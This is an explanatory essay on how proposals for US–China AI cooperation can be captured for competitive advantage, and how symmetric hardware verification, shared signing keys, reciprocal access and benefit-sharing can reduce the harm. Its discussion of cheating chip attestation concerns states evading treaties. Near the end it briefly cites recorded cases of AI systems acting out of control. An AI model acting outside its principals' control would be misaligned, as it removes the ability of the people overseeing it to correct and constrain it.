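# Designing AI cooperation proposals so that competitive capture does little harm

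## How proposals for AI cooperation are turned to competitive use

A proposal for AI cooperation is a plan under which governments or companies competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) would accept common limits, check on one another or share something of value. Most such plans concern the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and most stem from a fear that a race between them will leave too little time to make very capable systems safe. Rivals sometimes cooperate. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies, and the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limit their strategic weapons. However, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models AI restraint between two countries, acknowledges that such agreements are rare.

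Competitive capture is the unintended use of a cooperation proposal, or of the argument for it, to gain an advantage over a rival. A method for checking that both countries obey a treaty may help one of them hold the other back. A warning that AI could escape human control may persuade a government to build it faster. Little research deals with competitive capture under any name, so the evidence is mostly indirect and comes from related subjects such as arms control and export policy.

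### Who writes the proposals, and what they contain

Research nonprofits write the most detailed proposals for AI cooperation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would let any member state request an inspection on any other member's territory. The AI Futures Project released Plan A in July 2026, which would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither had to worry about the other cutting corners and racing ahead. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, instead argues for a joint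 US–China laboratory that would be the best in the world.

Companies and governments that compete in AI also write proposals for cooperation. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, a proposal that the China Media Project, a research group, has examined sceptically. Rivals of OpenAI or China will ask what the proposer stands to gain from the rules, and may suspect capture before any has happened.

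Three elements recur in these plans. Verification means checking that the parties keep their word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Inspectors might, for example, visit the data centres where companies train and run AI. Reciprocal access lets each side see, test or be told something only if the other may too. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the major powers begin by telling each other where their main AI data centres are and how advanced their internal systems are. In September 2026 the United States and China did at least agree to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).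 Benefit-sharing means giving other countries computing power, use of AI models or income from AI, often in return for their accepting rules.

### Why a rival might take only part of a plan

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the temptation to race as a simple game. Two countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for people on most economic and military tasks, receives a larger prize than the second. The countries are equally likely to be first if they choose the same pace, and a country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. But if either accelerates, the technology becomes more dangerous for both. A country gains by accelerating when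 the increase in its chance of winning, multiplied by the difference between the two prizes, exceeds the harm it expects from the added danger.

In an invented example, the first prize is worth 100 and the second 40, a lone accelerator wins the first prize 70% of the time, and acceleration by either country or both costs each country 10. If both hold back, each can expect 70. If only one accelerates, it can expect 72 and the other 48. If both accelerate, each can expect 60. Each country therefore does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both end up 10 worse off than if they had held back. If the cost rises to 20, a lone accelerator can expect only 62, so mutual restraint holds, but only while each country believes the other is holding back. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too.

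A cooperation plan between two rival countries might include a tool for slowing AI development, which both are supposed to use on themselves. Either country would gain more by using it only on the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states may refuse to limit their own AI because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Their rivals would benefit from that disadvantage, so a government might prefer slowing its rival's AI to carrying out the whole plan.

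Governments can be selective about inspection in the same way. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely entangled that inspectors could hardly check one without learning secrets about the other. They conclude that states will prefer to compete and keep their military assets hidden. Such a government would still like to know what goes on in its rival's data centres. Governments can also take what they want from safety research. RAND, an American policy research organisation, warns in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) that many techniques for making AI safer are dual-use, so a country could accept them in the name of safety and use them for something else.

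### Four routes of capture

The most direct way to turn a cooperation proposal to competitive use is to apply its tools to a rival without accepting the same limits. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces American restrictions on chip exports partly to "compute governance", the idea that AI can be controlled through the specialised chips it runs on. On Triolo's account, people who were first concerned about the misuse of AI in general came to focus on China, and in October 2022 the United States unilaterally imposed sweeping controls. The same chip location checks that could support a treaty binding both sides can also support one-sided export controls.

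A government can also attach a proposal's name to its own project. "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly, first referred to a shared international laboratory and later became a label for the European Union's own AI build-up. Such a label lets a government use the language of cooperation in public while funding a competitor. It can do this without any technical instrument, as long as the name has a good reputation.

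In other cases, the warning of danger becomes a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because a "healthy lead" would leave room to slow down later and get safety right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that this argument assumes China would not start a preventive war in the meantime and that an American government with a lead would choose to use it for safety. Aschenbrenner still hoped for cooperation, in the form of an international safety regime overseen by Washington, but he put the race first.

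Lastly, someone can reword a proposal so that the rival must refuse it. Critics usually have in mind the Baruch Plan of 1946, the American scheme for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a similar offer, the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out in 2024. A group of allies would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' chips, then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies. The Chinese Communist Party could accept only by giving up its monopoly on power. Such terms turn an offer to share benefits into a demand, and the rival's predictable refusal can then be used as evidence that it never wanted to cooperate.

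None of the four requires bad faith. Aschenbrenner may well have believed his argument, and an official who borrows a monitoring tool for export control may think of it as a safety measure. Motive matters less to someone designing a proposal than what a competitor can do with its parts.

### Residual harm

Capture does not always make matters worse, since the rivals might have done much the same without the proposal. Residual harm is the harm a captured proposal adds to what the rivals would have caused anyway. Estimating it requires comparing what happened with a guess at what would have happened without the proposal, and most disagreement about capture is about that guess.

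The chip controls show how much it can matter to subtract the harm that would have happened anyway. Triolo blames the controls for hundreds of billions of dollars in disruption and for blocking progress on international safety rules. But Triolo also names a second source for them, an enthusiasm in Washington for "choke point technologies", which had its own supporters among officials and critics of China in Congress. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some controls would probably have come without compute governance. The residual harm of compute governance as an idea is therefore only what its advocates added, perhaps an earlier start or a wider scope. Nobody has measured that harm, but the total harm from the controls is far too high an estimate of it.

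The same caution applies to talk of a race. Companies had commercial reasons to invoke China whether or not anyone had warned about uncontrollable AI. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how thoroughly large AI companies adopted national security language in their advice on the government's 2025 AI Action Plan. When a safety advocate's warning appears in such advice, it may have influenced the wording more than the conclusions.

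The baseline is not always a full race, however, and the residual harm is not always small. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. Transformer notes that the country's main AI strategy document does not mention AGI, although its latest Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths towards it. If that reading is right, an argument that convinces Washington it is in a race could help start one. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) describe the mechanism, in which Chinese leaders who came to see American AI as a threat to their rule might cut corners on safety or even go to war. A captured warning can therefore do more damage the less the rivals were already racing.

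Some measures could do almost no harm, or even some good, if they were turned to competitive use. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay to repair security flaws in open-source software, the freely available code on which much of the world's computing depends. Even if China did nothing in return, users there and everywhere else would be safer.

### A test for proposals

A rough calculation brings these considerations together. Let p be the chance that the rivals jointly adopt a proposal and B the benefit if they do. Let q be the chance of capture and H the residual harm. The expected value of the proposal is

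pB − qH.

In its simplest form the test treats joint adoption and capture as separate outcomes, and counts the remaining possibility, that everyone ignores the proposal, as zero. The following figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Take a proposal with a one-in-five chance of adoption (p = 0.2), an even chance of capture (q = 0.5) and a benefit of 80. If the residual harm is 60, the value is

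0.2 × 80 − 0.5 × 60 = 16 − 30 = −14.

The world is better off without it. If a change of design brings the residual harm down to 10, the value becomes

0.2 × 80 − 0.5 × 10 = 16 − 5 = +11.

Governments are as unlikely to cooperate in the second line as in the first, and as likely to misuse the idea. The proposal breaks even at a harm of 32. An author who left the harm at 60 and tried to reach +11 by persuasion alone would have to raise the chance of adoption from 20% to just over 51%, which is impossible while the chance of capture stays at 50%. When adoption is unlikely and capture is likely, reducing the harm from misuse can achieve more than making the proposal more popular.

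The formula simplifies a good deal, because capture comes in degrees. A government might use chip monitoring against its rival while still admitting inspectors to a few of its own sites. Splitting q into the chances of mild and severe capture allows for this. With a 30% chance of mild capture (harm 10) and a 20% chance of severe capture (harm 60), the expected harm is 15 and the same proposal is worth +1. Whether the value is positive or negative now depends on guesses about which kind of capture is more likely, and there is little evidence for such guesses.

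A more serious difficulty is that p depends on the design, so one cannot lower H and assume that p stays the same. In the model behind *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries can sustain cooperation only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation supportable through month 31.8, while doubling it rules cooperation out from the start. An author who removes a powerful monitoring tool because a rival might misuse it could therefore make the agreement unworkable. Adding monitoring can create the opposite problem. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet feasible. More inspection may make a treaty possible sooner, but it also lets each side learn more about the other if the treaty becomes a cover for spying.

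Capture can also make later proposals less likely to succeed. The American AI Action Plan, published in the summer of 2025, opened by stating that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that when the plan appeared, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence of a general effect. But if capture discredits the people on the other side who would have to argue for joint adoption, then p falls for every later plan, and H should include that loss.

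## The case for verification that applies equally to both sides

Symmetric verification means compliance checks that cover both sides, reveal the same kinds of facts about each, and are not controlled by either side alone. It would be harder for a government to use a plan's checks only on its rival if they worked only when both sides took part.

Suppose the United States and China each agree to prove that no training run in their data centres has exceeded a certain size. If American officials later lose interest in the treaty but want to keep watching China, they will need Chinese data centres to keep producing the proofs, and China can stop. The proofs the Americans already hold are of little use, since each shows only that China kept within the limit. Capture may be as likely as ever, but it would do little harm.

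Symmetry might also make adoption more likely. A government that fears a foreign power could spy on it or switch off its chips has less reason to refuse a tool that can do neither. However, no rival states have run such a system for AI. Most of what follows on the technology comes from engineering proposals, and the people who wrote them also made most of the estimates of how ready it is.

### Proving a fact without revealing a model

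Suppose a country has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. It could open its records to foreign inspectors, but those records would also show how its engineers build their models. Secure hardware offers a way to prove that the country stayed under the limit while keeping the rest of its records private.

The two sides first write a program that adds up the operations and compares the total with the limit. Experts from both countries read the code, then record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single line.

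Secure boot makes sure the chip runs only approved software. When the chip starts, code permanently built into it checks the digital signature on the next piece of software and loads it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way. The chip can then issue an attestation, a statement of which software it is running, signed with a private key that never leaves the chip. Officials abroad can check the signature with the matching public key.

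All this depends on keeping the private key secret. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake the chip's location. Tamper-evident seals and sensors guard against this because they can reveal that someone has opened the equipment. Stronger enclosures wipe the key when opened, so the chip can no longer sign anything.

The agreed program runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The program takes in the records of the training run and releases only the agreed answer.

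Large training runs use thousands of chips, so the system has to combine their records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips attach signed receipts to their results. If the receipts from three clusters show 3, 4 and 2 × 10²⁵ operations (invented figures), the protected program calculates a total of 9 × 10²⁵ but reports to the foreign government only that the run stayed below 10²⁶. The country must also show that it has left nothing out. If its chips could have performed 12 × 10²⁵ operations in that period, it needs further receipts to show that the remaining 3 × 10²⁵ were used for other work or went unused while chips were idle.

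When one country tests another's model, the developer wants to hide the model and the tester wants to hide the questions, because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass. A protected environment can keep both secret and release only the score. According to Petrie and colleagues, engineers have already built prototypes of such tests.

This method cannot verify some facts. A chip can count operations, but the count does not show whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. A proof about declared data centres also does not rule out a secret one.

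### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or around an AI chip that can report on or limit how the chip is used. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are an ambitious version, based on a concept by the researcher David Dalrymple. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor would encrypt data, keep the receipts and sign claims. Forcing the enclosure open would wipe its secret keys and could destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The design would be open source so any government could examine it.

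The same device could enforce rules as well as report. It might block a training run above a limit, or not work without a licence. This difference matters a great deal for competitive capture, because a device that enforces can stop its owner's work, while the owner of a device that only verifies can always decline to produce a proof. Petrie and colleagues argue that devices that only verify would give states no coercive power they did not already have.

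Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that agreements based on verification alone would probably be more stable. Their model sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and the value of losing a race at 0. Let V be the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and w the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win. Cheating does not pay as long as

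V × (1 − d) × w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat has a better than 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough, so the result depends heavily on how much governments want to win. Under verification alone, a country that detects cheating can respond at once, which keeps the cheat's chance of winning close to one half. Under enforced rules, a country that had secretly learned to break them could race ahead while the rules still restricted its rival's chips. It could also refuse to sign any update that would fix the weakness it was exploiting.

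None of this is ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect that very strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years. They judged that early versions could not achieve Dalrymple's original vision, in which chips would enforce agreed rules by themselves and report nothing to anyone. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one variant. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that the protected environments on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips. They were therefore suited to small checks on single chips and could not yet verify a full frontier training run.

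### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six largely independent layers of verification rather than relying on a single device. Any one of them could in principle verify compliance if fully built. The last column of the table is an inference from how each layer works.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Could one side use it alone? |
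|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log and sign traces of their activity | Some versions are common, but not yet secure against hostile states | Yes, if it controls the chips' design and keys |
| Network taps | Vetted devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Devices and methods of analysis need development | Only with access to the data centre |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems | Only with access to the data centre |
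| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready, with uncertain effect | Partly, by recruiting informants |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Mostly ready, with uncertain effect | Only with access to the staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the other side | In use | Yes |

The report outlines plausible answers to every implementation problem it identifies, but it predicts that cheats could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. It rates chip features as the most revealing layer. However, a chip-designing country could take over chip features more easily than the other technical layers, so treaty drafters might prefer taps and sensors even if they are somewhat less precise.

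### Four design choices that decide symmetry

The first issue is whose chips are covered, because a likely route to building verification devices starts with only one side's. Petrie and colleagues sketch a path in which American export controls create early demand by requiring foreign data centres to show where their chips are and how they use them. Governments would later extend the system to everyone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) supports this order, since export enforcement would test the tools while bringing the United States an immediate benefit. But if the wider agreement never comes, Washington will be able to monitor foreign data centres without opening American ones to monitoring. Joint trials on a few chips from each side would teach engineers less, but they would also leave less for one side to turn to its own advantage.

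Signing keys determine which chips and software the system accepts as genuine. A state that held all the keys could certify doctored chips in its own data centres so that the chips appeared to comply. It could also send its rival's chips new software that reported more than the treaty allowed. Aarne and Petrie suggest making each major power an "approver". Factories would build every approver's public key into the guarantee processor, which would accept new software only if every approver had signed it.

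A verification mechanism's output determines how much it can reveal if captured. Full logs would expose a model's design, its training methods and perhaps its data. Location checks also vary in how much they reveal. They time a signal between the chip and a trusted "landmark" computer to estimate the distance, and usually identify little more than the country. A landmark close to the data centre could locate the chip much more precisely, which would interest a government planning sabotage. Petrie and colleagues describe a safer version in which the chip measures its own distance and reports only that it is inside a permitted area. Under a symmetric treaty, both countries would run the same program and receive the same kind of answer.

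The power to change rules or switch off chips is the most dangerous to leave with one state. A chip's owner can block an incoming stop signal, so a reliable off-switch has to work through a licence that expires. A government that issued all the licences could shut down a rival's data centres by declining to renew them. Sharing this power between two governments helps only if either one's signature is enough to keep a chip running, so that neither can stop it alone. If both signatures were required, each government could stop the other's chips.

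Aarne and Petrie find similar traps in the procedure for updating rules. Every approver would have to sign a new rule, and the old rules would expire after a few months unless some of the approvers extended them. If an extension needs a majority of three approvers, two can withhold it and make demands on the third. If it needs only one signature, a state can agree to stricter rules and then secretly renew the old ones for its own data centres. A system that only verifies, with no licences or compulsory updates, avoids these problems.

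Even a proposal that makes good choices on all four points cannot stop a government from reading the published research and building a one-sided version. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that others could repurpose verification mechanisms for harmful ends, and that research on these mechanisms could help people evade them. A symmetric proposal can therefore still do harm through what it teaches a state that wants to act alone. Research on expiring licences would probably help such a state more than research on taps that need the other side's permission. It also matters which institution does the research. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a verification team inside an American government project to build AGI. The team would pursue international collaboration on standards, but its tools would at first belong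 to one of the competitors.

### When inspection reveals too much

Rivals may refuse even a balanced system of checks. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but what it reveals may also help the monitoring side attack or win an arms race.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of the effort. Leaving out a discount for delay, a deal can deter cheating if

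[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 20, G = 50 and k = 2, monitoring must catch at least 25% of unfinished efforts. But beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If that level is below 25%, no agreement is possible, however much both sides would save. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness did not create this risk, some level of monitoring would always support a deal.

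Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a striking example of what amounts to the capture of an inspection system. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials then read Iraq's resistance as evidence that it had weapons to hide. When inspections can be used this way, a rival may have to refuse them even if it has no weapons to hide.

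Better design can ease the trade-off. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The later treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. The same idea applies to computing, where a protected environment can release only the agreed answer.

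Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral monitor, trusted by both sides, that reports only whether each side is complying. Petrie and colleagues intend flexHEGs to fill that role. It is uncertain whether flexHEGs could, since inspectors would still have to visit data centres to look for tampering, and some of those sites may also do military work.

### When knowing a rival's progress adds danger

Monitoring can also do harm without helping anyone to attack, because a country that learns how close its rival is may take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winning team's AI causes a disaster with probability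 1 minus the team's safety level.

Suppose two teams are competing, the maximum capability is 2, and each team regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. When neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is zero. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add one point of risk in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams compensate by taking risks, and the chance of disaster rises to 1 in 3. When both teams know both capabilities, it reaches 5 in 12, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

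Even in this model, full information is sometimes less dangerous than partial information. If the rivalry is half as intense and the maximum capability is only 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60% with no information, 82% when teams know only their own capability and 73% when they know everything.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, question the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, teams that discover they are close together may cut corners, but teams that discover they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a formula for how much a lead is worth. If both countries pause, the front-runner wins with probability

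1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. A lead of 1 gives an 88% chance of winning when σ is 0.5, but only 62% when σ is 2. Nobody knows which value is closer to the truth for advanced AI.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. But a firm that learns it is losing may become more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position in a simplified race influenced how safely that player acted, though this finding came from exploratory analysis and the experiment did not test monitoring.

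Together, these models support checks that confirm each side is within a limit without revealing who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know more or less about capability but have no agreement to verify, so their result is a better argument against publishing progress reports than against proving compliance. Proof that a rival has stayed below a limit still reveals something about its progress, though less if the limit is well above what either side has built.

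### Equal rules with unequal effects

A Chinese official might object that symmetric rules would still favour the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips. An American-designed security feature could contain a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie take this fear seriously, citing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that the countries design the sensitive parts together, justifying every choice to each other. If they cannot work together, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would accept a result only when both processors agreed.

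Double processors make false reports difficult. But if a device locks down whenever its two processors disagree, one side could disable the other's chips by hiding a flaw in its own processor that triggers a disagreement. It would be safer for a mismatch to cancel the report and leave the chip running.

Inspectors could also take random devices off the production line and disassemble them. Testing one device in a thousand would catch a batch of 1,000 doctored chips about 63% of the time, but a batch of 100 less than 10% of the time. That may be enough to prevent a large secret training run, but it is poor protection against theft, since a single compromised device might be enough to copy out a powerful model. Taps and sensors outside the chip reduce the need to trust its designer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the harder problem of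 recording a cluster's traffic without any processor that both sides must trust.

Unequal secrecy is harder to fix with engineering. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections do more harm to a state that controls its press and runs the relevant sites through its military, because visitors may learn things there that are already public elsewhere. Narrow outputs reduce this difference but don't remove it. The limits can also be unequal, because the leading country loses more of its advantage under the same cap on computing power. Aarne and Petrie expect a leader to prefer a narrower promise not to threaten other states' security, while countries that are behind would push for caps that preserve the balance of power.

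An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy outlet, questions the assumption that arms control must preserve parity and symmetry. A proposal can accommodate this point because protection against capture comes mainly from shared control, so the burdens need not match exactly. China might admit inspectors to fewer sites and accept more sensors in return. Both governments would still hold the keys, and neither could read the other's logs or switch off the other's chips.

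## The case for reciprocal access and shared benefits

Checks that neither side controls alone are hard to misuse, but they offer governments little except reassurance. Proposals for reciprocal access or benefit-sharing also reward each side for taking part, either by letting it see the rival's safety tests or by giving it computing power, models or money.

Capture of such a proposal might even do some good. Suppose the United States offers a group of poorer countries time on its AI chips purely to keep them away from China, and China answers with a bigger offer. Neither government cares about cooperation, yet the poorer countries end up with more computing power than they would otherwise have had. Residual harm would then be below zero. In the earlier worked example, a proposal was worth +11 when capture did 10 units of harm. If capture does 10 units of good instead, the proposal is worth

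0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 16 + 5 = +21.

Reciprocal access puts similar pressure on a government that only wants to learn about its rival, because it has to reveal more to learn more. In an invented example, seeing the other side's test results is worth 8 to a government and showing its own is a loss of 5, so it gains 3 from a fair exchange. More detailed records might be worth 15, but to get them the government must hand over records of its own, at a loss of 9. This stops working if the government can get away with lying. If forging its results is a loss of only 1, the government gains 7 by forging them and 3 by sharing the real ones.

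Whether such a proposal is safe therefore depends largely on what the two sides exchange, and on how easily either could fake it.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Rivals have shared safety technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Even a Soviet government that cared only about its own advantage could have done little with them except make its weapons safer.

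Few parts of AI safety research are this easy to share. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals work on it together. One is that joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a safety technique that also made models perform better. Another is that cooperation could advance the rival's capabilities, either through the results or through knowledge and equipment provided for the project. For example, American companies that set up joint ventures in China to reach its market also significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry, notably in semiconductors.

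Cooperation can also expose secrets about other sensitive technology. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI-run cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would share with a rival. Lastly, a hostile partner could use the cooperation to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software or using borrowed computers for something else.

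Two honest partners could still speed up dangerous AI or accidentally leak a secret. Planting backdoors and misusing computers require intent, so they are closer to competitive capture, and a design that assumes good faith will not prevent them.

### Why verification and protocols carry less risk

Bucknall and colleagues assess these risks in four research areas: verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not advise against work on any of the four.

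Research on verification suits this kind of cooperation because it mostly confirms claims that someone has already made. A method for proving how much computing power went into a training run does not help anyone build a better model. The partners can also confine their work to facts that both already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory carrying only certified sensors whose resolution was agreed in advance.

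The remaining risks mostly involve hardware. Designing a mechanism for a chip could require deep knowledge of it, and inspectors who count chips in a data centre may also notice its security systems. A partner could plant a backdoor that lets it feign compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders large rewards for finding flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or shared rules for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They carry little risk because their drafters mainly write down what all the parties already know, without touching any AI system. But protocols are more political than research, because states and companies often use international standards to advance their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese organisations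 pushed favourable standards through a United Nations telecommunications agency and then enforced them on foreign companies in China. They regard this as more the exception than the rule, but it is still a form of capture. Drafters could limit it by writing standards that specify results, so that no country has to buy another's technology to comply.

Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use to study safety. Most of it is general-purpose, so a partner could easily use it for harm. But on a shared system, each partner is more likely to notice what the other is doing, which makes a large secret advantage less likely. Some testing software reveals almost nothing about its makers. For example, the British government's Inspect is a general framework for running tests on models.

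Evaluations measure what a model can do. They are more likely than verification to reveal what a developer would rather hide, because an evaluator looks for something new while a verifier checks a claim. Tests of whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons also draw on sensitive knowledge that could leak to the other side. The British and American safety institutes have tested models together, but their governments are allies.

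This ranking covers only risk. Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to compare benefits, so the safest area for cooperation may not be the most useful.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The most prominent current example of reciprocal access is an agreement Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Washington in September 2026. Their governments had held one dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that the leaders had agreed to hold talks again.

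A chatbot's mistake may have hurried American and Chinese negotiators toward an agreement. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN story about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the spring of 2026. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. American aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the negotiators met in New York, but neither government has linked it to the agreement.

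The US and Chinese governments published almost identical clauses on an AI dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the White House's announcement that the two governments had "established" a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes an agreement "on the establishment of" the dialogue and places the next exchange in November. Both governments also promised a communication channel for incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese clause refers only to AI.

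Neither text requires either government to disclose anything specific. The parties to the dialogue will exchange views, and each can decide which to share. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

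The threshold for sending a warning matters because AI incidents are now common. Huxiu cites a British organisation that recorded 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026, about ten a day. Officials would receive more warnings than they could use if there were no threshold, and might receive none if each government set its own. Huxiu describes the threshold as the main dispute. American negotiators had proposed alerts about serious threats to national security, and China wanted equal terms so that the United States could not decide alone what counted as such a threat.

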